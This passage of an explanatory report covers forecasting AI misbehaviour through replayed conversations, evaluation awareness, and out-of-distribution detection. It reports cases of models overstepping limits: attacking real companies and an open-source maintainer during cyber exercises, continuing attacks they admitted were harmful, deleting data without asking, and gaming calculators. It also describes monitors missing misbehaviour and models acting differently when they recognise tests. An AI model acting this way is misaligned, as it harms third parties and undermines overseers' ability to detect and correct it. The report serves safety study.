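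forecast ÷ live rate = (forecast ÷ replay of own conversations) × (replay of own conversations ÷ live rate)

With a perfect simulation, the largest error for any kind of misbehaviour would have been about 2.5-fold. Changes in the conversations can therefore explain at most a factor of 2.5 of the 21-fold miss, and flaws in the simulation explain at least a factor of eight. Williams and colleagues have since replaced the software they suspect was the main cause, which ran the model differently from ChatGPT's own software.

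In terms of the transport formula, the simulation's errors in the failure rate within each condition mattered more than the change in the mix of conditions. This is good news for OpenAI, because engineers can fix a simulation but can't control what people ask. However, the breakdown covers only one model change, between two versions of the same product a few months apart. A release that changed how people use ChatGPT could shift the mix of conversations much more.

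Misbehaviour rates in deployment also change without a new model. For a typical kind of misbehaviour, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than it did between that model and the next, although OpenAI was also adjusting its instructions to the models during those weeks. The researchers measured GPT-5.4 for only two weeks, starting a week after its release. A forecast accurate for those two weeks might have been wrong for the following month.

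Later results suggest that the simulation has improved. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report released with the model, reports that rates in a replay of GPT-5.5's own conversations differed from the live rates by a median factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for dishonesty and similar behaviour. Several of the errors for dishonesty and similar behaviour were too large to be chance. The replay for GPT-5.6 contained no calculator hacking.

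Improving the simulation has made its earlier forecasts harder to check. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) published forecasts for GPT-5.5 and described them as experimental. By the time live data arrived, OpenAI had changed the procedure so much that it could not fairly compare the forecasts with the data.

### Replaying the work of agents

A coding agent may call tools hundreds of times in one task to read files, run programs and send network requests. Each result depends on the state of other systems at that moment, which researchers often can't restore. They also can't safely give an unreleased model access to the live systems, because it might cause the damage they are trying to forecast.

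Williams and colleagues instead used a language model to simulate the tools' responses. They tried this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. To keep the responses plausible, they gave the simulator the original run, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of earlier tool calls and their results, and read-only access to network services. A judge model then compared the real ending of each task with the simulated one and chose which was real. It mistook the simulated ending for the real one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these resources and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

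A simulation can look real and still give the wrong rate of misbehaviour. Suppose a real search through a company's files sometimes turns up a forgotten password, but the simulated search never does. The simulated results would look normal, but the agent would never get the chance to misuse a password. A better check is to replay a model's own tasks in simulation and compare the rate of misbehaviour with the rate in the original runs. When the researchers did this with GPT-5.4, the rates roughly matched.

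The GPT-5.6 card partly compares the simulation with live use. The simulation indicated that GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three models in that release, would more often do things that a user would strongly object to, such as deleting data from cloud storage without asking. When OpenAI monitored its employees' use of Sol, it saw increases "of similar magnitude". That is encouraging, but OpenAI gives no rates for the monitored use. Some of the replayed tasks came from employees' work with an earlier version of Sol, so the simulation was not purely a forecast.

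OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a later replay in which Sol and its successor Astra each continued the same 54,218 internal tasks. The monitor flagged severe misbehaviour 73 times for Sol and 34 times for Astra. A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance, and the counts are consistent with a true reduction of about 30% to 70%.

It is less clear whether Astra misbehaves half as often in live use. The monitor relies largely on agents' written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than Sol to write anything incriminating in it. The measured improvement may therefore be partly due to the monitor missing more misbehaviour. Astra's reasoning also mentioned that it might be in a test more often than the reasoning in the original runs did, but excluding the tasks where this happened hardly changed the comparison. OpenAI treats the result as evidence about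 use inside the company, not as a direct measure of safety outside it.

A model with a low average rate of misbehaviour can also have a very high rate in unusual tasks. The monitor flagged severe misbehaviour in 0.135% of Sol's ordinary coding tasks. On some of the hardest problems in ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, Sol attacked a service outside its assignment in 55.4% of runs. Those runs used its highest effort setting and lacked the usual safeguards. OpenAI designed this test after agents working on ExploitGym problems had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Replaying employees' everyday tasks would have given little warning of such attacks, because few of those tasks combine a nearly impossible problem with a forbidden shortcut.

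### Public chats as a stand-in

Researchers outside OpenAI cannot replay its private conversations, so Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested the public dataset WildChat as a substitute. It contains a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, from users who received free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in exchange for sharing their chats. Sheahan and Carroll replayed about 100,000 of these conversations with five newer OpenAI models and compared the results with the rates of misaligned behavior in live use.

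The correlation between forecast and live rates was 0.65, and 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the live rate. For three of the models, Williams and colleagues found that forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.4 when based on WildChat and 1.75 when based on recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts also correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in 64% of comparisons, where guessing would be right half the time. An outside auditor could use such forecasts to tell a common problem from a rare one, but not to detect a 50% increase in a problem's rate.

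WildChat conversations revealed calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at about the rate seen in live use. The people who wrote those messages had never used a model that did this, but they had probably asked for plenty of arithmetic, which was enough to trigger it. Old conversations can therefore expose a new fault if they contain the situation that triggers it.

The forecasts were much less accurate where the situation was new. For the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely tied to agents, such as lying about tools, Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times as large as for the rest. A few very large errors may account for much of that figure, since the paper puts the mean error for all kinds of dishonesty and similar behaviour at 3.6-fold. Still, the weakness is unsurprising, because about two-thirds of the conversations had at most two user messages and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

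Outsiders usually can't read a model's private reasoning. When Sheahan and Carroll withheld it from the grader, the mean error rose only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold. The error rose much more for concealed uncertainty, which can't be identified without evidence of how sure the model was.

The same public conversations also allow comparisons between companies. Sheahan and Carroll replayed 10,000 of them with 15 models from four developers and used GPT-5.4 to flag apparent misalignment. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that creates high-stakes situations to provoke misconduct, and their ranking on Petri almost matched their ranking in the replayed chats. This might be because models' behavior in everyday chats is related to their behavior when much is at stake, or because Petri's overall score mostly reflects ordinary faults, such as making things up. Sheahan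 and Carroll do not claim to know which explanation is right. They had misalignment rates from deployment only for OpenAI's models, so they could not check the ranking of the others against actual use.

### What replayed conversations leave out

A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. By the 3/n rule, researchers would need to simulate about 30 million conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A service that handled 100 million conversations a day would produce about ten such failures daily. OpenAI says its current simulations cannot measure behaviour rarer than about one message in 200,000, and it continues to use adversarial tests for rare and severe harms.

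Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the conversations in which failures are likely, then reweighting the results to estimate the true failure rate. Finding rare failures would then take fewer replays, provided someone can tell in advance which conversations are risky.

Past conversations also can't show what people will ask of a model with new abilities. If a chatbot gains the ability to buy things, its old records will contain few serious requests to buy anything, so they offer few chances to test whether it buys the wrong thing. Williams and colleagues caution that their results do not show the method would still work after a sudden change of this kind.

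Even among existing uses, the main study's sample left out business accounts, conversations with attached files, other companies' software that runs on OpenAI's models, ChatGPT's temporary chats, and conversations from users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. People who choose a temporary chat may well be asking about more sensitive matters than people who don't.

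Each simulation also stops after one reply. A model that gradually draws a user into a delusion over forty messages would write only one of them in the simulation, after earlier replies from a different model. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve the researchers' forecasts.

The researchers use the same grader before and after release, so a consistent grading error affects the forecast and the measured rate equally. If the grader misses half of all lies, a forecast of 50 per 100,000 may match the measured rate while the true rate is 100. A match shows that the simulation reproduces what the grader would flag in live use, but the grader's accuracy needs separate evidence. OpenAI acknowledges that its grader is less precise for fabricated facts.

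OpenAI has also tested how well its monitor for coding agents would recognise a kind of misbehaviour that nobody had described to it. Researchers reran the monitor on known severe cases after removing the relevant category from its instructions. According to OpenAI, the monitor still rated 95% of the cases at level 2 or higher on its severity scale, but fewer than half at level 3. Human reviewers mainly read cases at level 3 and above, so they would have missed more than half of these cases. OpenAI says it is building further checks for unusual cases at the lower levels.

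The audit of GPT-5.4's live conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour. Williams and colleagues calculated that it should have found any kind that occurred at least once in about 35,000 replies, assuming that the audit never overlooks a kind that appears ten or more times in the sample. So far, they have been able to test that assumption on only one new misbehaviour, calculator hacking, which was fairly common.

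### Scoring the forecasters

In *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour* (2024), Alan Chan of GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, proposed that regulators or companies test how well people can predict a model's behaviour. In such a prediction evaluation, a developer would first submit its model and test results to a regulator. The regulator would then prepare further tests of the same abilities with more varied inputs, describe them to the developer, and ask it to predict, without running them, which ones the model would pass. If the developer's predictions were little better than guesses, the regulator could demand more testing, impose closer monitoring or block the release.

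A developer that can't predict the next set of tests probably can't predict live use either. Success at predicting tests is weaker evidence, because the developer might only have become good at predicting tests that resemble one another. Chan also raises the objection that a regulator could run the additional tests instead of asking anyone to predict the results. That would be enough if the tests covered everything that mattered. The argument for scoring predictions is stronger for live use, where nobody can run all the relevant cases in advance.

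OpenAI's study applied a similar idea to live use, and its results bear on some of the questions Chan left open. Chan suggests comparing a developer's predictions with those of people who know only basic facts about the model. An even simpler baseline is to predict the same rate as last time, and the correlation of 0.91 is much less impressive when compared with that.

Chan also argues that a forecast that makes a model look too safe may deserve a heavier penalty than one that makes it look too dangerous. Williams and colleagues mostly used error measures that treat the two alike. Under Chan's rule, the five large underestimates for GPT-5.4 would have counted heavily against OpenAI. Developers could avoid the heavier penalty by always forecasting the worst, so Chan proposes also examining the reasoning behind forecasts and penalising developers who consistently overestimate.

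A scoring scheme would also need a rule about changes to the method. OpenAI had good reasons to improve its simulation after publishing the GPT-5.5 forecasts, but the change meant that nobody could score them. A regulator could require developers to keep the old grading procedure and run it once more on live conversations after each release, even if they have built a better one.

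## Do systems behave differently when they recognise a test?

A replayed conversation gives a useful forecast only if the model behaves as it would in a live one. The transport formula needs the same assumption. This is plausible for a car in the rain, because water on the lens blurs the image on a test track just as it does on a public road. But a language model can pick up signs that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and its behaviour may depend on whether it believes the situation is real. "Believes" here means only that something in the model tracks whether the situation is real and affects what it does.

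Suppose a model misbehaves once in 10,000 tasks that it classifies as tests, and once in 100 that it classifies as real. If it recognises 99% of tests, testers will measure a rate of 0.02%. If it mistakes 5% of live tasks for tests, its live rate will be 0.95%, nearly 50 times as high. Running more tests of the same kind would only make the 0.02% estimate more precise.

Simple software can also behave differently when it recognises a test. In 2015, Volkswagen admitted that its diesel cars detected laboratory emissions tests and ran their full pollution controls only then. Engineers wrote that rule on purpose, but a language model could learn similar behaviour in training without anyone intending it.

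### Recognising a test, mentioning it and acting on it

A model may be able to recognise a test without mentioning it, and may mention it without acting differently. Williams and colleagues measured whether GPT-5.2 could recognise tests and whether it mentioned them. They collected records of the model working in live use, in replayed conversations and in conventional tests, and had a fresh copy of GPT-5.2 classify each complete record as live use or a test. They also searched the model's private reasoning for statements that it was in a test of its alignment (whether it behaves as intended), and for "metagaming", which is reasoning about how someone will check or score the work.

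| Source of the records | Classified as a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 62% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76% |
| SWE-Bench (programming) | 100% | 0% | 29% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.5% |

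In every conventional test, including two not in the table, the detector classified 98.9% to 100% of records as tests. It relied mostly on obvious formatting features, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. Most of the live conversations it mistook for tests came from users who were trying out the model's abilities or wanted help with schoolwork.

In the tests for scheming (secretly working against the developers' wishes), the detector classified only about one record in 10,000 as live use. A model that misbehaved only when it believed its situation was real would almost never have misbehaved in these tests.

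But the detector was asked whether the record came from a test, and nobody had asked the working model that question. The score measures how well GPT-5.2 could recognise a test from a finished record, and the working model may never have considered the question during the task. A low score wouldn't prove that a model can't recognise tests, either, since a model with a reason to hide the ability could deliberately answer wrongly.

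The model's reasoning is better evidence of what happened during the task, but it leaves out anything the model didn't write. In the reward-hacking tests, GPT-5.2 could recognise every record as a test when asked, but its reasoning mentioned an alignment test in only 1.2% of them. The lack of a mention is also becoming weaker evidence that a model didn't recognise a test, because models can now solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests models before release, gave models mathematics problems to solve without written working. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about six minutes.

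UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) presents these findings as part of a wider decline in people's ability to oversee AI systems. In 96% of runs of one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, 凤凰网科技 reports. The figure doesn't show how often the model concluded that it was, and there is no comparable figure from live use. If the model considered the possibility just as often with real users, doing so would not help it tell tests from live use.

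To test whether a model acts on its belief about whether a situation is real, an experiment has to change that belief while keeping the task the same. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, did this with an internal research model. During a cybersecurity test, the model had broken into outside companies' systems while describing them as part of a simulation, and had stopped when it recognised a real company's name. The researchers reran the test from that point, with another model simulating the results of its actions, and it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of reruns. They then wrote the opening of the model's next piece of reasoning. The model backed off every time when they wrote that the situation was real, never when they wrote that the internet was simulated, and in 14% of reruns when the opening was neutral.

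So this model's belief about whether it was being tested could determine what it did. However, a sentence placed in a model's own reasoning influences it much more strongly than the clues it would normally come across, and even the neutral opening seems to have had some effect. Every rerun was also a simulation, so the researchers could compare a model that believed the test was real with one that recognised it as a test, but not with one in live use.

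### The safe-to-dangerous shift

Some AI safety researchers think that this last limit is fundamental. A test of an untrusted agent has to prevent it from doing serious harm, because it might try. Live use can't fully prevent harm, because an agent must be able to change things to be useful, and that also makes it able to damage them. This difference, which the researchers call the safe-to-dangerous shift, remains however realistic the test is in other ways, and a capable agent could look for it.

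An agent that usually can't tell tests from live use could still misbehave only in live use. Suppose it misbehaves only when it is certain that a task is real, which happens once in 10,000 live uses and never in a test. It will pass every test, but at a million live uses a day, it will misbehave about 100 times a day.

The argument also applies to attempts to measure evaluation awareness. Before release, researchers have no live records of the new model to compare with its tests. They can compare its behaviour in a fake test and a fake deployment, but both have to be safe, so a model that treats both as tests is right. A model can also recognise live use from a seemingly trivial clue, such as a date after the release when every test carries an earlier one.

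Making tests more realistic can put people outside the test at risk. In July 2026, UK AISI found that agents it was testing had used their open internet access against real people and organisations in a small number of runs. It had given them this access so that they would have the same tools as a real attacker. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests, tightened control of internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran. These precautions are sensible, but they also give a model more signs that it is in a test.

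One reply is that a difference between a test and real use matters only if the model can detect it. In the chat experiments, GPT-5.2 took replayed conversations for tests about as rarely as live ones, so it had almost no basis for treating them differently. An agent gets much more evidence than a model that writes a single reply to a recorded conversation, because it sees the results of its actions. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, a UK AISI study, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) left GPT-6 Astra out of one set of experiments because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results. The similar rates for GPT-5.2 are also averages over ordinary conversations, in which a model can usually do little harm. A model might still recognise the rare live situation in which it could do a great deal of harm.

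Another response is to release the system in stages, so that it faces real situations while the possible damage is small. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues for this using the case of Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic put the model through a 24-hour alignment review before wider use inside the company, but the most worrying behaviour appeared only later, in monitored internal use. A limited release can therefore reveal behaviour that tests miss, but it can't rule out that a model is behaving well only until it has more power and less supervision.

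The argument shows what a sufficiently capable model could do, but it doesn't establish whether today's models do it. In the test incidents it examined in 2026, Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempts to evade oversight. The models had instead mistaken real systems for part of a test.

### Real systems taken for a simulation

The incidents involved four Claude models in seven runs of cybersecurity exercises built by the same outside partner. Each model was given a fictional target and told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software in a public repository. Fifteen outside machines installed it, probably all belonging to security companies that scan new software. The model then used access gained from one of the machines to enter a company's live database.

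In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models regularly called the internet a simulation. By September, it thought it had been wrong to make strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said. It now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning and recklessness as well as the open connection.

When separate copies of Mythos 5 were shown each result from the run on its own, they judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly done so in only three cases, about 1%. It had described 72% of the results as part of the simulation and had not addressed the question for the rest. This difference is evidence of bias, because the model could recognise signs of a real system when it saw them in isolation but rarely did so during the task.

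A further experiment reran the model from the point where it was about to commit to its plan. When the researchers added signs that the internet was real, such as genuine-looking certificates, the share of reruns in which the model described it as real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it kept acting outside its permitted environment stayed at about 45%. The model abandoned its original route in every rerun only when the latest result included an explicit statement that the system was live on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing in 22% of reruns.

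Reminding Mythos 5 of the rules had a strong effect that weakened within a few turns. The model stopped in 90% of reruns when the latest message said that only the systems named in the task were in scope, but in only 40% when the same reminder came three turns earlier. Anthropic suspects that the model's own continued activity makes it more likely to keep going, so part of the problem may have little to do with whether it thinks it is being tested.

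In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise, because it shared the fictional company's name and was reachable from the exercise's network. The model attacked much less often in reruns that included clues that the attack was unauthorised. Being better at telling real targets from fictional ones would not have helped, because the model was wrong about what it was allowed to do.

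The internal research model's behaviour also depended on whether it had an approved way to give up. In the original exercise, it had none. When its assigned target shut down automatically mid-task, the model went looking for it on the open internet. In reruns, the researchers told the model that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed and it gave a valid reason. It then always stopped within four turns of finding the target gone.

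### Telling the model that the target was real

UK AISI's July incident also involved Mythos 5, but there the internet access was deliberate and the usual cybersecurity safeguards were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst run, it submitted harmful code to an unrelated software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI says no real-world harm resulted.

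Järviniemi and colleagues replayed this run in a simulation with no internet access. In long tasks, a model periodically works from a summary of what it has done. The researchers took the summary from just before the model submitted the code and inserted as many as 16 statements or hints that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test and that the internet was real. They either let the model continue for up to 50 turns or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

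After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16. When the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it usually stopped, but still went ahead in 3 of 25 runs.

Anthropic's researchers had stopped the same model by adding a single factual line. They put the line in the latest result, before the model had committed to a course of action. In UK AISI's replay, the additions were in a summary of earlier work, and the attack was already under way. The model's tendency to continue what it had started could explain the different results, although the two incidents also differed in other ways.

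Five other models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, also frequently continued attacks that, when asked, they said would do harm. This gap between their answers and their actions depended on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three of the models, including Mythos 5, showed a clear gap. The models may also have continued because they recognised that the replay was a simulation. Their answers to direct questions count against this explanation but don't rule it out, because a model may rely on different assumptions when it answers a question and when it carries out a task.

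The seventh model, Claude Opus 5.5, never continued the attack. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because it more often reasoned that someone might be testing its alignment, a suspicion that generally led models not to attack. Evaluation awareness can distort a result in either direction. A model may look worse in a test than it would in live use if it thinks the people in the exercise are simulated, since it then has less reason to hold back, and may look better if it thinks someone is judging its conduct.

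The researchers recommend counting bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model has said that it is in a simulation. That seems right, since Mythos 5 said this while attacking real targets in these incidents. Good behaviour from a model that suspects an alignment test deserves more caution.

### How far the incidents apply to ordinary use

All these runs were hacking exercises without the safeguards of a released product, and the Anthropic runs each took between 10 and 34 hours of active work. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told Claude to carry out a cyberattack, and found that the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. It also searched about 481 million records of tests, training and other internal work. A first scan picked out 9.2 million for closer review, which found no further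 incident of similar severity. The rate of 9 in 43 in UK AISI's exercise is compatible with a handful of cases among 9.2 million records, because very few of those records would have involved a model in a comparable position. Neither figure estimates how often such behaviour would occur in customers' use.

The underlying faults also appear outside hacking. In a business simulation, Claude Fable 5 found reasons to take part in price-fixing, which it had earlier described as unethical. Models can also mistake ordinary use for a test. At a million live conversations a day, the detector's 5.38% would mean that GPT-5.2 would call about 54,000 of them tests if asked. The 0.018% would mean that in about 180 of them it states in its reasoning that it is in an alignment test. These figures don't show whether it behaves any worse in those conversations.

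Biased reasoning can also defeat a safeguard that depends on reading it. Anthropic tested a new monitor that reviews a model's reasoning after the event for sabotage and extreme recklessness. It would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated.

Anthropic's pre-release tests had shown no sign of misalignment this severe. They had never included a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no intended solution within its scope. Nobody had anticipated this combination of familiar features.

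Anthropic has since built simulated exercises of this kind. In one of them, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. The newer models acted harmfully only after writing that their surroundings were simulated. That was true in this exercise, so it is hard to know how often they would act harmfully on the real internet.

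## Can a system tell that it has left the conditions it was tested for?

A decision architecture does not need a plan for every surprise if it can detect that something is wrong and then respond safely. A system can have one of these abilities without the other. The hospital robot that drove into the flooded corridor could have stopped safely, but it did not detect the water. In April 2026, a Waymo car detected a flooded road and drove into the water anyway.

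### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Researchers call inputs from outside the training conditions "out-of-distribution". A typical detector scores how unusual each input is, for example by measuring its distance from the nearest training examples, and raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold.

A low threshold catches more surprises but also causes more false alarms. The Good–Turing estimate from the robot's log was that 37 in 10,000 obstructions would be of a new kind. A detector that flags 90% of those and 1% of familiar obstructions would raise about 33 correct alarms and 100 false ones per 10,000 obstructions. At 40 obstructions a day, that is roughly one alarm every two days, which a dispatcher can easily handle. For a language-model agent used a million times a day, a detector with the same false-alarm rate would raise about 10,000 false alarms a day. How sensitive a detector can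 be therefore depends on what happens after an alarm.

The score also measures how unusual an input is, not how dangerous it is. Carol singers in the corridor would get a high score but do no harm, while a slippery, freshly waxed floor might look ordinary in the robot's camera images.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a popular way to choose the threshold because its guarantee holds however poor the score is. Suppose the engineers record the highest score in each of 99 normal deliveries and set the threshold at the 95th score from the bottom. If the next delivery is also normal, the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%. This is because its highest score, ranked with the other 99, is equally likely to take any of the 100 places, and only the top five are above the threshold.

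In general, with n past scores and an accepted false-alarm rate α, the threshold is the score in place (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, and

P(new score ≤ threshold) ≥ 1 − α

For a classifier, the same method produces a set of possible answers, such as "bed or trolley", that contains the right answer with probability at least 1 − α. Statisticians call this probability the coverage. The rest of the system can treat a large set as a sign that the classification is uncertain.

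The ranking argument relies on the scores being exchangeable, meaning that every order of the same scores is equally likely. Scores are exchangeable when the deliveries are drawn at random from one fixed mix of conditions. A delivery through a puddle from a burst pipe comes from outside that mix, so the guarantee doesn't cover it. Its score might be far above the threshold or, if the scanner can't detect the water, as low as on any other day.

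Even when the guarantee holds, it limits only false alarms. A detector that gave every delivery a random score would satisfy it and catch 5% of the surprises. The 5% limit on false alarms is also an average across all deliveries. If one delivery in ten is at night, half of the night deliveries could set off false alarms without breaking the guarantee.

Robotics researchers use this method to detect when a robot is about to fail. *FailureSpot* (2026) tests it on three models that turn camera images and instructions into movements. Each model attempted 500 runs, and they succeeded in 81%, 61% and 54% of them. The detector's threshold is based on successful runs on tasks it has already seen, and it varies during a run because normal scores do too. The conformal guarantee therefore applies to further successful runs on the same tasks. For new tasks, researchers have to measure the detector's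 accuracy, as *FailureSpot* does.

*SAFECAST* (2026) points out that researchers generally calibrate failure detectors under the original conditions, even though robot models are sensitive to changes in live use. It proposes adding deliberately altered examples to training and calibration. This should help with changes that resemble the alterations, but researchers have to think of those alterations first.

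The detector that *SAFECAST* builds on uses the robot model's own internal representations. This is efficient, but the monitor may then miss the same problems as the model. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of models that predict the consequences of actions, warns that components with shared data and representations can fail together. In its hypothetical example, a robot approaches a partly hidden obstacle and loses track of where it is. The model then predicts a clear path, and a monitor that uses the same representation may detect nothing unusual.

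### When detection cannot be learned

In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) examined whether more data is all that better detectors need. They call detection learnable if some procedure, trained on enough familiar examples and no unfamiliar ones, gets as close as desired to the lowest error that detectors of the chosen type can achieve. The same procedure must do this in every situation under consideration.

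Researchers have proved that learning to detect unfamiliar inputs from familiar examples alone is impossible in general. It is impossible, for instance, when familiar and unfamiliar inputs can look the same. Suppose a shiny patch in a hospital robot's camera image is sometimes polished floor and sometimes water. In a hospital with sound pipes, the detector should ignore the patch, but in one with leaking pipes it should usually raise an alarm. If the training images are taken only when the floors are dry, they look the same in both hospitals, however many there are. The robot will therefore learn the same rule in both, and the rule will be wrong in one of them.

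Detection can also be unlearnable when the two kinds of input never overlap. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) showed that standard fully connected neural networks can then learn it only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but the number of possible greyscale images of just 100 by 100 pixels has about 24,000 digits. A guarantee that holds only with enough examples may be of little use if it requires far more examples than anyone could collect.

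Fang and colleagues also find that a system can learn to detect unfamiliar images when they differ clearly from familiar ones in both subject and style, and that some popular methods have theoretical support under suitable conditions. But they conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, strengthened one of the impossibility results and identified more cases where detection works. They used a looser definition of learning, which doesn't require a limit known in advance on the number of examples needed. Even under this definition, detection can fail when familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap, because the two can still be arbitrarily close together.

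Detecting unfamiliar inputs becomes possible if every one of them lies more than some known distance from all the familiar ones. The detector can then accept any input within that distance of a familiar example and flag everything else. It never misses an unfamiliar input, and it raises fewer false alarms as it gets more examples. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors do well on benchmarks partly because the benchmarks' familiar and unfamiliar inputs are separated in this way.

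The hospital robot can only measure the distance between sensor readings, and its scanner can give identical readings for a flooded corridor and a dry one, making the distance zero. A cheap moisture sensor near the wheels would help more than a million more scans, but someone would have to anticipate water on the floor to install one.

### Language-model agents that should stop

A language-model agent may have all the information it needs to see that it shouldn't act, and act anyway. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tested 17 models on paired versions of tasks, one that the agent should carry out and one that it should decline. On average, the models were right 80.6% of the time when they should act and 59.1% when they should abstain. Inability to do the tasks doesn't fully explain the gap, because even among pairs whose tasks a given model could solve, the median agent failed to abstain in 41% of the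 cases that called for it.

Two of the best models had almost the same combined score but different strengths. Gemini 3.1 Pro acted correctly in 90.5% of cases and abstained correctly in 65.4%, while Claude Opus 4.7 scored 76.5% and 79.0%. Opus 4.7 was the only model better at abstaining than at acting. Across models and types of task, higher scores for acting tended slightly to go with lower scores for abstaining (a correlation of −0.25). The correlation is weak enough that a model could be good at both, so the trade-off doesn't seem unavoidable. Stronger models have appeared since July 2026 and may do better.

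Training may be part of the cause. *PhantomBench* (2026) cites earlier findings that models trained to be helpful tend to answer even unanswerable questions, and that larger models do so too. Its own test asks models about invented concepts, and how a model handled these reliably predicted how it handled rare real ones. This helps testers, who can't list every rare thing a user might mention but can invent as many concepts as they like. The method works because the model has learned little or nothing about either kind of concept. A familiar request in unfamiliar surroundings, such as an ordinary command to delete files on a mislabelled server, poses a different problem.

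### Handing over to a simpler controller

The simplex design avoids part of this problem because it doesn't need to recognise unfamiliar inputs. It pairs a complex controller that engineers can't fully verify with a simple one that they can. The simple controller takes over before the system reaches a state it can't recover from.

In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, the computer scientist Lui Sha explains the principle with a program that sorts lists. Suppose engineers have a slow sorting program they have proved correct and a fast one they can't verify. They let the fast program rearrange the items but not add, remove or change any. When it finishes, a verified checker checks the order in one pass. If the order is wrong or the fast program misses its deadline, the slow one sorts the list. The list always comes out sorted, whatever is wrong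 with the fast program. Sha notes that the proof would still hold if a human replaced the fast program.

Even when a system can't check whether a command to a moving machine is correct, it can often check what state the command would put the machine in. It can then allow any command that keeps the machine within the range of states the simple controller can handle. Sha's example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight-control software is complex and written for that aircraft, while the backup uses control rules from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for more than 25 years. The normal software should keep the aircraft within the limits where the backup can fly it.

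Sha says engineers must prove that faults in the complex part cannot corrupt the simple part, that the simple part runs in time, and that it works despite every fault in a stated list. *Real-Time Reachability for Verified Simplex Design* (2016) adds that the switching logic needs verification too. Some later versions instead check the backup's plan while the system runs, so engineers don't have to verify the backup controller in advance.

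The list of faults can omit conditions that nobody anticipated. Suppose the hospital robot's simple controller only brakes. On a dry floor it stops the robot within 25 centimetres, so the switching logic hands control to it when an obstacle is 30 centimetres away. On a wet floor with a fifth of the grip, the robot needs 1.25 metres to stop and hits the obstacle. The software did what its engineers had proved it would do, but their proof covered only a dry floor. The sorting program doesn't have this weakness, because sorting a list doesn't depend on the surroundings.

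The simplex design protects very well against surprises inside the complex controller, such as a learned model that suddenly produces nonsense. Its protection against surprises in the outside world is limited by how accurately the engineers described that world. Many simple controllers also rely on stopping, which an aircraft can't do in flight.

### Waymo's flooded roads

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross and "proceeded at reduced speed". Four days later, Waymo's safety board decided to recall 3,791 driving systems. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), the regulator's letter about the recall, warns that entering such water can cause a loss of control.

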